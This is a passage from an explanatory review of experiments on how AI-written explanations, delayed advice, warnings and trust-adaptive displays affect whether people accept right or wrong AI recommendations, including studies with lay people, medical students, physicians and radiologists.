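Mishra and colleagues warn against taking this as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. The effect of explanations on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between right and wrong advice. Each participant also saw only four wrong recommendations, so the experiment could have missed a sizable effect. The results are compatible with explanations reducing overrides of wrong advice from 40% to about 32%, or increasing them to about 44%.

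Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by about three percentage points. The gain would have been smaller if more of the advice had been wrong, just as the invented reviewer's accuracy would have been lower.

One-sided explanations in the entrance-exam experiment and written explanations in the used-car experiment both raised acceptance of right advice more than acceptance of wrong advice. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern for answers without sources but the reverse for answers with them. The claim that explanations are equally persuasive whether the advice is right or wrong is therefore probably too strong. But no written explanation in these experiments clearly made people better at catching errors.

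The used-car experiment also tested how people respond to a cue that gives no evidence of whether the advice is right. Half the participants saw two extra verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one only on the specifications. The researchers chose the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether these two verdicts agreed or disagreed, which made W and R for agreement equal in the rule above.

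Seeing the two verdicts agree nevertheless made people more likely to follow the overall advice, while seeing them disagree did not change their decisions. Across all the listings, people who saw the extra verdicts followed correct advice more often than those who did not (74.7% of the time versus 69.8%), but they overrode wrong advice less often (35.8% versus 41.9%). Both differences were significant.

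Participants followed a sensible rule, since two opinions that agree are usually better than one. They could not have known that the researchers had made agreement meaningless in this study. A user who assumes that wrong advice rarely comes with convincing reasons makes the same kind of mistake.

An explanation may also have opposing effects on the same person. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026), 200 people classified prices with help from an AI, and some of them saw a feature-based explanation of each prediction. The researchers counted how often people gave up a correct first judgement to follow wrong advice.

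Explanations were meant to make the system seem more transparent, and transparency was directly associated with fewer of these harmful switches. But it was also associated with more trust in the AI's competence and a stronger sense that the AI was responsible for the decision, both of which were associated with more harmful switches. Helpful switches, in which people gave up a wrong first judgement to follow correct advice, showed no comparable effects.

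Opposing effects like these could partly cancel out, so an experiment may find no overall effect even when both are real. The evidence for each path is weaker than evidence from a randomised comparison, because the researchers could randomly assign explanations but not trust or a sense of responsibility. People who trust AI more may have been readier to switch anyway. The result on responsibility does, however, match what Skitka found in her flight simulation.

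### Explained rejections in a field experiment

People in laboratory tasks like these have little reason to care about the outcome. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of explanations on real proposals. Its 228 evaluators screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, and made 3,002 decisions on whether to advance an entry. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject the entry, and some saw the recommendation with written reasons for it.

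Explanations made evaluators more likely to follow the AI, especially when it recommended rejection, but their decisions were no better than those of evaluators who saw only the recommendation. In the 2025 version of the paper, people made better decisions with AI advice than without it, whether or not the advice was explained. In the latest version, however, only unexplained recommendations improved decisions, as Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*. Explanations also substantially increased wrongful rejections, in which evaluators turned down entries that an expert panel thought should go forward.

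According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, evaluators in the latest version agreed with the AI about 75% of the time whether or not it gave an explanation, compared with 54% for those who worked alone. Explanations seem to have changed which recommendations people followed more than how many they followed. They led people to follow more of the AI's rejections, so fewer weak entries went forward, but more good ones were rejected too.

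Someone who only became stricter would produce the same pattern without getting worse at telling good entries from weak ones. Whether this is harmful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If an early round of screening lets a weak entry through, a later round can still catch it, but nobody looks again at a good entry that was turned down. "Wrongful" here means contrary to the opinion of four experts, and doesn't reflect how the projects turned out.

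Okoone reports that the researchers attribute the pull towards rejection to negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news more weight than good news. Another possible reason, based on the likelihood argument, is that nearly every early proposal has gaps, so a language model can write a convincing case against good and bad ones alike. A convincing reason to reject a proposal may therefore be weaker evidence than a convincing reason to accept it.

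In the 2025 version, Lane and colleagues found that evaluators followed the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across criteria. The used-car buyers responded similarly when two verdicts agreed. Consistency between independent reviewers would be good evidence, but a single model wrote all the reasons in this study.

An earlier version of the paper, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, compared objective criteria, which evaluators could settle from facts, with subjective ones, which called for personal judgement. Explanations made no significant difference when the AI gave an objective reason for rejection. On subjective criteria, evaluators followed explained recommendations 12 percentage points more often than unexplained ones. The effect was similar for the 72 experts and the 156 community screeners. This difference between the criteria fits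 Fok and Weld's view that explanations help only when people can verify the answer, since evaluators can verify little about a subjective judgement.

The earlier and latest versions of Lane and colleagues' paper differ on whether explanations increase or reduce scrutiny. In the earlier version, which used records of evaluators' mouse activity, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the AI when it recommended rejecting an entry on objective grounds, especially if they had seen an explanation. Lane and colleagues took this as a sign of increased scrutiny. According to the latest version, as quoted by Wright, explanations suppress "productive overrides" (those that correct an error) by "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

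Both findings can be true, because the first compares evaluators who engaged a lot with those who engaged little, while the second is the average effect of giving people explanations. A few evaluators may have used the explanations to find faults in the AI's reasoning while most read them and moved on. The findings are also based on different measures, since an override is productive only if the AI was wrong. An evaluator who clicks a lot and then rejects good advice has scrutinised it without improving the decision.

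The mouse data are weak evidence that explanations increased scrutiny. Evaluators chose how much to click, so those who clicked more may already have been more sceptical. The researchers suggested that some may have been looking for material to justify a decision they had already made. The evidence that explanations reduced productive overrides is stronger, because the researchers assigned explanations at random. To establish that people read the explanation instead of verifying the advice, researchers would also need to know how closely people examined the proposals themselves with and without explanations.

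*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which people decided whether to accept an AI's suggested changes to a hospital shift plan. When the suggestions came with explanations, people looked more at the explanation and less at the plan. The researchers concluded that people had relied on the explanations instead of checking the suggestions themselves. Yet explanations did not significantly change how many suggestions people accepted or how confident they were.

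## How the user's expertise changes the effect of explanations

Most people need a document to check an explanation, but an expert can often use what she already knows. For example, a pensions adviser who reads in an explanation that fund B charges 0.2% may remember that it also charges for early withdrawal. Someone who doesn't know this can only judge whether the explanation sounds right without looking it up.

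### What an expert brings to an explanation

An expert often has her own answer before she reads the system's reasons, so if the system's answer differs, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. How much weight she should give her own answer depends on how likely it is to be right. HealthDay's *Performance of AI, Human Readers Compared for Skin Lesion Diagnosis* (2026) reports that in a study of 652 physicians, those with less than three years' experience classified 68.2% of skin lesions correctly, those with more than ten years 74.2%, and the best AI model 72.2%.

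If physicians' errors are unrelated to the AI's, then in cases where only the physician or the AI is right, an experienced physician is right about 53% of the time and an inexperienced one about 45%. A novice therefore acts reasonably in deferring to the AI, and even an expert has little reason to settle a disagreement without looking further.

Expertise also helps people decide what to check. The adviser might skip all the explanation's claims about fund B and instead check the withdrawal charge, which the explanation omits.

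An expert is more likely to recognise a false step in an explanation, although knowing the subject may not be enough. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment in which a biased AI model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. Explanations highlighted the irrelevant information the model was using, such as low bone density, but did not help the clinicians recover the lost accuracy. They presumably knew that bone density was irrelevant, but may not have understood that the highlighting meant the AI had relied on it.

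Expertise may also make checking cheaper and more effective. For the woman with the retirement savings, a check cost £80 and had a 60% chance of exposing a mistake. For the adviser, the same check might cost £10 and have a 90% chance. The adviser may also learn more from the explanation itself. Suppose both women find 90% of the explanations for right advice convincing, but the adviser finds only 40% of those for wrong advice convincing, compared with 85% for the client. If 10% of the advice is wrong, an unconvincing explanation raises the chance of error to 40% for the adviser but only 14% for the client, so the adviser can tell much better which recommendations to check. These figures are invented, and none of the medical experiments below timed a check.

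### Lay people and physicians judging skin conditions

*Nature Medicine* published a comparison of lay people and primary care physicians in August 2026. An earlier preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), describes the experiments. Its main figures match those that DHInsights reported for the published version in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026).

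In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI's prediction was correct for ten of the 12. Some participants saw only the prediction and the AI's confidence in it. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from a language model. A separate image classifier made the predictions, and the language model generated explanations supporting them whether or not they were correct.

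| Shown to lay people | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Prediction and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Prediction and similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Prediction and written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations had the largest effect in both directions. Compared with the prediction alone, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away another 6.5 when it was wrong. The net effect was positive because the AI was right five times in six, though the overall differences between the displays were not significant. On these figures, lay people would do worse with written explanations than with predictions alone if the AI were right less than about 58% of the time.

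The explanations applied a real diagnostic criterion to an ambiguous feature more often than they described features that weren't in the photograph, which was rare. When the AI mistook a harmless mole for melanoma, its explanation was that the two halves of the mole did not match. Asymmetry is a warning sign, but a reader has to know that harmless moles can be asymmetrical too in order to question the diagnosis.

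In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a harder task, looking at 12 images of skin conditions and entering up to three possible diagnoses for each. The AI that assisted them was right in about 79% of cases. Without help, the physicians' first choice was right 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points, and a written explanation raised it by 17.7, the smallest gain of any display. When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever display they saw.

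Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice. The lead author, Orson Xu, told Zewe that a clinician checks the AI against a diagnosis she already has in mind, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. That is plausible, but accuracy is a poor test of whether these physicians resisted wrong advice. They were right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not fall much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one would have followed bad advice without becoming less accurate.

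The researchers also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, so this comparison avoids the difference in difficulty between the lay and medical experiments. A larger share of students than physicians were "deferential", meaning that they got a case right only when the AI did. But on an open-ended task, this label also fits someone who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis and gives a different wrong one. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the physicians' greater knowledge rather than how readily they accepted the AI's advice.

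The physicians' larger problem seems to have been relying too little on the AI. With its help, their first-choice diagnosis was right about a third of the time, although the AI was right in nearly four out of five cases. Even when any of their three diagnoses could count as correct, they were right only about 60% of the time.

This may help explain why the physicians did best with the prediction alone, if they really did. The 8.1-point gap between the prediction alone and the written explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.268), and the data are compatible with anything from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written explanations to a 4.4-point advantage. If the gap is real, one possible reason is that the physicians mainly needed the name of the condition and could recall the rest once they saw it. Another is that an argument gave them more to object to, and objecting to advice that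 is usually right tends to cause mistakes. Poor explanations are a less likely reason, because the pattern was similar for explanations that dermatologists had rated highly.

Written explanations made the physicians' confidence a better guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with a written explanation and 0.08 without AI, and the benefit persisted when the AI was wrong. Lay people's confidence, by contrast, became a worse guide to their accuracy when a written explanation supported a wrong prediction. Physicians who know they are unsure have a reason to order a test or ask a colleague, but the experiment allowed neither.

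### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Explanations look more useful in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues. 101 US radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan.

One group worked without AI, and the others received advice from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The standard format gave a single diagnosis with little or no explanation. The differential diagnosis format listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with a short justification for each. The third gave step-by-step reasoning leading to one diagnosis.

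Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than the standard group, and 9.7 points more accurate than the differential group. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors.

Their other results make this doubtful, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers.

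| Format of the advice | Cases GPT-4 got right | Radiologists followed right diagnoses | Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% |
| Differential diagnosis (first on the list) | 65% | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% |

The ranges depend on whether the explanation was correct. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with the standard format, so the reasoning did not appear to help them catch errors. Mistakes in the reasoning also did not make them less likely to follow a right diagnosis. They followed 94.0% of right diagnoses when the reasoning contained mistakes and 90.8% when it was correct.

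GPT-4's better answers could explain much of the improvement. With step-by-step reasoning, it got one more diagnosis right out of 20 than with the standard format, which alone could raise a radiologist's score by up to five points. It got three more right than it did with its first choices in the differential format, which could raise the score by up to 15 points and so account for the whole 9.7-point advantage.

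Spitzer and colleagues tried to separate the two effects. Step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage when they adjusted statistically for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong. Accuracy in those cases was 89.6% with the standard format, 95.8% with a differential diagnosis and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. The second comparison is fairer, but it leaves out the cases where the format most affected GPT-4's answer.

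The differential format produced the most overreliance. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five conditions looks complete, so radiologists stop thinking of others. GPT-4 also made a different and larger set of wrong first choices in this format, and some of these may simply have been more plausible.

The radiologists' expertise made little difference to how the formats ranked. Step-by-step reasoning tended to do best among general radiologists, among specialists working on cases from their own field, and at different levels of experience. But everyone in the experiment was a qualified radiologist, so the result provides little evidence about people who know much less.

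### Medical students with a right answer to lose

The cleanest test of adding reasons to advice comes from a study of medical students. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 students in their fourth to sixth years at a Chinese medical school. Each student worked through 15 prescription scenarios, for a total of 3,855 decisions across the study. In each scenario, students divided 100% probability among five options, saw advice from ChatGPT-4o and then revised their probabilities. They earned more for putting a high probability on the right option.

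The AI's advice was right 73% of the time. Explanations raised the probability that students chose the right option from 87.4% to 93.7% when the advice was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the advice was wrong. Overall, explanations raised the probability by 3.3 percentage points. *AI Transparency Paradox*, an undated draft by Khanna, Wang and colleagues, gives slightly smaller effects for the same experiment.

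Because every student answered first, the researchers could see what the explanations did to right and wrong first judgements.

| Student's first choice | AI's advice | Probability on the right option, no explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 96.2% | 96.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 35.7% | 21.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 74.6% | 88.4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 4.9% | 3.6% |

Explanations mattered most when the student and the AI disagreed. They led students to abandon wrong answers, but also right ones. Making an independent judgement first therefore gave students only limited protection against wrong advice. Even without an explanation, students who had started with the right answer assigned it a probability of only 35.7% after seeing wrong advice.

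Khanna and colleagues also worked out how accurate students must have believed the AI to be. If an adviser picks the right one of five options with probability μ, and its errors fall equally on the other four, then its recommendation should change a student's odds on the recommended option as follows:

odds afterwards = odds before × 4μ ÷ (1 − μ)

If the AI is right 73% of the time, a student who starts at 30% should rise to about 82%. If she rises to 85% instead, she is treating the AI as right about 77% of the time. When the AI was right, students with explanations behaved as though its accuracy were 88.2%, which is 15.2 points too high. Students without explanations behaved as though it were 83.9%, so most of the overestimate was present even without explanations.

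*Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations made their diagnoses significantly less accurate, while correct explanations did not significantly improve accuracy compared with no explanation.

### Why the results for doctors differ

Two further experiments complicate the claim that doctors resist bad explanations. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays, and written explanations led them to overrely on the AI. Factually correct explanations misled them into agreeing with the AI when its diagnosis was wrong. Specialists did somewhat better in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, where 76 dermatologists scored 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% with plain AI advice.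 However, while 34 of them did better with explanations, 20 did worse.

The main experiments differ in too many ways for anyone to rank lay people, students and doctors by how well they use explanations.

| People | Task | AI's accuracy | Order | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 623 lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Melanoma or harmless mole | 83% | Varied | Right or wrong choice |
| 153 primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Name the skin condition | About 79% | Varied | Right or wrong first diagnosis |
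| 101 radiologists (Spitzer and colleagues) | Name the disease from a scan | 65–80%, depending on format | Not varied | Right or wrong diagnosis |
| 257 medical students (Khanna and colleagues) | Choose one of five options | 73% | Student first | Probability on the right option |

The difference in tasks alone could produce much of the contrast between lay people and physicians. Rejecting wrong advice automatically gives the right answer when there are only two options, but a physician choosing among hundreds of possible skin conditions can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. The way the outcome is measured also matters, because Khanna's measure changes when a student becomes slightly less sure of the right answer, while a count of correct diagnoses does not.

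The explanation formats are just as hard to compare. Xu's language model justified another system's prediction, while Spitzer's generated its own prediction through reasoning. The physicians' lower score with written explanations therefore doesn't contradict the radiologists' higher score with step-by-step reasoning. The AI's error rate also affects every overall result, as it did for the invented reviewer.

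Whether advice comes before or after the user's own judgment could matter for experts too. When physicians saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis, a larger share were classed as deferential. Among those given written explanations, the increase was 19 percentage points. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* treats this as physicians' weak point. But the order did not significantly affect their final accuracy, and the measure of deference has the flaw described above.

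Random assignment lets each experiment isolate some effects. Khanna and colleagues can attribute the changes they found to the explanations, because the same AI advised students with and without explanations. Xu and colleagues can separate the effect of the type of explanation from the effect of the order in which people saw it. Spitzer and colleagues can compare three formats, each as a whole, but they cannot separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the better diagnoses that came with it. Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise, so students and physicians who do the same task may also differ in age, caution or experience with AI.

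None of these comparisons shows that experts checked the advice more. The studies measured diagnoses, probabilities and confidence, which do not show whether a physician compared an explanation with her training. Some radiologists in the group without AI reported using the internet, as they might at work, but this is not evidence of whether explanations made anyone look things up more or less.

### People who know a little, and experts who stop practising

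Someone who knows a little may understand an explanation without being able to test it. The woman with the savings knows that lower fees are better, so the explanation for fund B fits what she already believes, but she doesn't know enough to notice that the explanation omits the withdrawal charge.

Khanna's results for students offer some evidence on people who underestimate their own knowledge. The researchers divided the results by whether students' first answers were good and whether students were confident in them. When the AI was wrong, explanations cut the probability that competent but unsure students assigned to the right option from 22.4% to 10.0%. Across all the advice, right and wrong, this group lost 0.7 points, while students who were confident but less competent gained 9.9 points, mainly because explanations led them to abandon wrong answers.

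Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing explanations only to the less competent half would raise accuracy by 4.7 points, compared with 3.3 for showing them to everyone. The evidence for this policy is weak because the groups came from an exploratory analysis, competence did not significantly change the effect of explanations when the AI was wrong, and the "experts" were just the better-performing students. The policy would also withhold explanations from the people best able to judge them.

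A person's expertise can also change while she uses the system. The adviser knows about withdrawal charges because she has compared many funds herself. If the system compares funds for her for several years, she may forget which charges to look for, while its explanations remain as well written as before. In the earlier invented example, the share of explanations for wrong advice that she finds convincing would rise from 40% towards the client's 85%.

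That is a prediction, because these medical experiments did not follow anyone's skill over time. Spitzer and colleagues say that the long-term effects of such assistance on medical practice still need study. The control-room experiment by Manzey and colleagues did measure a small loss of skill over a few hours. Students whose aid had carried out repairs for them were slightly worse at controlling the system by hand afterwards, but could still diagnose faults, which they had kept practising. If professional skills fade in the same selective way, an adviser who still talks to clients every day could stay good at that but lose the ability to compare funds. Her results would not show the loss while the system was right, and Manzey's group detected the students' loss only because they took the aid away.

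## Ways of presenting advice that keep people checking

Designers can't count on users having an expert's knowledge, so they have tried to present advice in ways that make people think before accepting it. They have changed when people see the advice, how much of the reasoning they see, and which doubts are shown with it. Most of these changes led people to accept wrong advice less often in at least one experiment, but they often slowed people down or led them to reject good advice too. The experiments mainly recorded people's answers, so they provide little evidence about whether anyone checked the advice.

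### Judging first, or asking for the advice

Someone who has already formed an opinion has something to compare the advice with. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, participants picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in a photograph of a meal and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first and could then revise their choice, had to click a button to see the suggestion, or had to wait 30 seconds for it.

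When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same one 64% of the time and the right one 8% of the time. People using the three slower designs chose the AI's wrong ingredient 48% of the time and the right one 27% of the time. People with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time, so on these questions even the slower designs were worse than no advice.

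Across all questions, people found the right ingredient about equally often with the slower designs (57%) and the immediate ones (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these averages imply that the slower designs lowered success from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right. The three slower designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

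People found the slower designs more complex, rating them 2.95 on a five-point scale compared with 2.64 for the immediate ones. When the AI was wrong, people tended to do best with the designs they liked and trusted least. A company that uses customer ratings to choose how it presents advice could therefore pick the design with which people catch the fewest errors.

In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) tested different kinds of delay separately. Participants decided whether two photographs showed the same man, with help from an AI that was right 92.5% of the time.

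In the first experiment, 80 people saw the AI's verdict beside the photographs for half the pairs and had to press a key to see it for the other half. They requested it only 26.5% of the time. When they had to ask for the verdict, they did slightly worse on pairs the AI got right and slightly better on pairs it got wrong, though the improvement could be due to chance. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

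People also agreed with the verdict more often when they requested it than when it appeared automatically. They probably asked because they were unsure, which makes it harder to reject a wrong answer.

In the second experiment, 77 people always saw the AI's verdict, but for some pairs they saw a score for how similar the faces were only if they requested it. They requested it for 19.9% of wrong verdicts and 12.0% of right ones, so they were somewhat better than chance at telling when to doubt the AI. However, they agreed with the AI less often after requesting the score, and this made them less accurate when the AI was right. Looking at the score also does not count as checking the verdict, because the same system produced both.

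The third experiment had 86 participants. In one condition, they made their own decision first and saw the AI's verdict only if it differed from theirs, after which they could change their decision. The table compares this condition with showing the verdict from the start, and its figures are shares of all decisions.

| | Verdict shown from the start | Verdict shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
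| Rejected a right verdict | 5.58% | 4.01% |
| Accepted a wrong verdict | 2.12% | 0.90% |
| Made the AI's mistake without seeing its verdict | – | 1.92% |
| All errors | 7.70% | 6.83% |

When people saw the late verdict, they made fewer mistakes of both kinds. But sometimes they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no disagreement to prompt them to look again. Including these cases, they ended up with the AI's wrong answer in 2.82% of decisions, compared with 2.12% when they saw the verdict from the start. Total accuracy did not differ significantly between the two designs.

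Kokje and colleagues conclude that delaying advice can reduce overreliance while increasing underreliance. Their first experiment supports the claim about underreliance, because people who had to ask for the verdict often went without good advice. In the third experiment, however, people rejected correct advice less often when it came late. This may be because those participants always saw the verdict when they needed correcting.

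Judging first also helps only if people know enough to form a useful judgement. Most people can compare two faces, but the woman with the retirement savings is asking the system because she doesn't know which fund to choose, so her first guess would give her little to compare with the advice. Even people who judge well at first may doubt their judgement once they see the advice. Khanna's medical students lost most of their confidence in right answers when the AI disagreed.

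### Explanations with a step missing

Another way to make people think is to leave part of the reasoning to them. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong, Paananen and colleagues had 264 people look for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correct spelling and grammar in short texts. An AI suggested solutions with a full explanation, a partial explanation or none.

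People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, but they did better still with a full one. This is compatible with the cost-benefit account of Vasconcelos and colleagues. If people can verify the work shown in an explanation, removing part of it makes checking harder, because they have to work out the missing part themselves. Leaving out a step might help more when the full explanation is persuasive but hard to verify, but these two tasks don't test that well.

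In one part of *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson left the answer out of the advice. They gave about 400 people two difficult logic questions from the US law school admission test and asked them to estimate the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two photographs of jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from the language model GPT-4o and answered again. The advice on the logic questions was wrong half the time.

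One group read an argument that supported an option without naming it. On the jar questions, this group saw the calculation without its last step. A second group saw the full advice with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw the full advice with uncertain words highlighted. The table shows the results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the advice contradicted the person's first answer.

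| Advice on the logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and explanation | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Leaving the answer unstated clearly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. The drop in following right advice, from 66% to 58%, could be due to chance. There was a clearer drop on the jar questions, where the share of people who moved at all towards helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. People also took nearly twice as long over the advice on these questions, relative to the time they had spent on their first answer. Bo and colleagues suggest that some people did not think working out the answer was worth the effort.

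They conclude that such measures reduce overreliance but generally fail to help people tell right advice from wrong. On the logic questions, all three measures widened the gap between how often people followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice, but only the reminder's effect was statistically significant (p = .04). On the jar questions, none of the measures had a significant effect on this gap. The experiment shows that people became more cautious, but it was too small to rule out that the other two measures also helped them tell right advice from wrong.

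People answered 36.0% of the logic questions correctly on their own and 46.1% after seeing the advice. They would have reached 62.1% if they had chosen the right answer whenever either they or the advice had it.

### Warnings and statements of uncertainty

The reminder began "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". It added almost no time, and it was the only intervention that made people's confidence more accurate when they followed the advice on the logic questions. Their confidence rose less after they switched to a wrong answer than after they switched to a right one.

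However, participants had almost no way to verify anything. The researchers had asked them not to consult outside sources, and participants could not ask the model follow-up questions. If the reminder helped, it did so by making them think again about the argument.

Each person also saw only four pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show whether the effect would last. Bo and colleagues expect people to start ignoring a warning that never changes. In Skitka's much longer flight simulation, the word "Verify" beside every instruction made no significant difference to errors.

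Highlighting uncertain words did less to help people tell right advice from wrong, probably because it did not mark doubtful facts. A language model assigns a probability to each piece of text it generates. The researchers highlighted words in pink if this probability was below about 61%, and in red if it was below about 37%. If a model was equally likely to write "cheaper", "less expensive" or "lower-cost", the word it chose would be highlighted even if nothing about the fees was in doubt. A wrong fee would not be highlighted if the model gave it a high probability, so it would look safe.

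People who saw the highlighting rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful, and said it gave them less confidence. On the jar questions, the share who fully adopted helpful advice fell from 47% to 30%.

A confidence percentage for the whole answer is easier to understand, but it has had mixed results. In the meal experiment, some of the people who immediately saw the AI's suggestion also saw its confidence level whenever that was low. They did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, one display of uncertainty led people to make more web searches when the answer was wrong. Showing uncertainty can direct people's checking to errors only if the system is less certain when it is wrong.

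General warnings have a similar limitation, because they make every recommendation seem equally doubtful. People would know which recommendations to check if they were told where a system tends to fail. Suppose a system makes 100 recommendations to switch funds, and ten are mistakes. Thirty of the recommendations involve a fund with a withdrawal charge, and these include eight of the mistakes. As in the earlier example, a check costs £80 and has a 60% chance of exposing a mistake that would cost £2,000.

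| Warning | Recommendations checked | Cost of checking | Mistakes caught on average | Losses avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "One recommendation in ten is wrong" | 100 | £8,000 | 6 | £12,000 | £4,000 |
| "Most mistakes involve withdrawal charges" | 30 | £2,400 | 4.8 | £9,600 | £7,200 |

With the general warning, every check is worth £120 and costs £80, so a user should check everything. With the specific warning, she can skip the other 70 recommendations, where a check is worth only about £34. She catches slightly fewer mistakes but spends much less on checking.

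None of the experiments described here tested a written warning of this kind. The closest evidence is from the control room experiment, where students who had seen the aid miss an alarm became better at catching only that kind of failure. Reading about a failure may have less effect than experiencing it.

### Explanations matched to the user's trust

A warning that helps an overconfident user may make a distrustful one reject even more good advice. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) therefore changed the advice according to how much each person trusted the system at the time. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Lay people answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from a list of symptoms.

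Even when the advice was the same, doctors' trust strongly affected whether they accepted it. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% when it was higher.

In the adaptive version, people whose trust was below 5 saw a short argument for the AI's answer and had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test, people whose trust was above 8 saw one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.

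The researchers measured inappropriate reliance by adding the share of right advice that people rejected to the share of wrong advice that they accepted, counting only cases where they had first disagreed with the AI. When trust was low, arguments for the AI's answer reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task, and improved accuracy by 10% to 19%. When trust was high, arguments against the answer reduced it by 19% to 36% and improved accuracy by 8% to 20%. The widely quoted figure of 38% is therefore the best result when trust was low, and doesn't describe whole sessions.

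Showing the same texts every time worked less well. Doctors who always saw supporting arguments became less accurate. When the AI was overconfident and people trusted it a lot, those who always saw reasons against its answers did worse than those who never saw any. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people scrutinise such reasons less when they appear every time.

Making people wait ten seconds after seeing the AI's answer, with no extra text, also reduced overreliance when trust was high. But when trust was low, a ten-second message claiming that the AI was thinking did not reduce underreliance.

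The method also worked with a real language model, Llama 3.1. For each science question, the model generated ten lines of reasoning and gave the answer most of them reached. The system then showed a line of reasoning for that answer when the person's trust was low, or for the alternative, if there was one, when trust was high. Overreliance at moments of high trust fell from 56.4% to 42.4%, and underreliance at moments of low trust fell from 65.1% to 44.4%.

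These groups were small, with 30 lay people or 20 doctors in each. The method would also be hard to use in a chatbot, because users don't rate their trust after every answer and often never find out whether an answer was right. When the researchers tried to infer trust from people's behaviour, their best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with the trust people reported and was poor at identifying moments of high or low trust.

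Giving people arguments when they doubt a system also raises an ethical problem, since their doubt may be justified. Srinivasan and Thomason say that the method should not be used to manipulate people, and want systems to disclose that they are modelling users' trust. But a company that earns more when customers buy fund B could reassure the doubtful ones and never show the others a reason against buying.

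### Developers' rules for language models

A chatbot writes each answer afresh, so its developer has to use training and general rules to influence how it presents advice. OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, which it updated on 29 October 2026. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, under these rules, models should be open about what they do and don't know and should help users make their own decisions.

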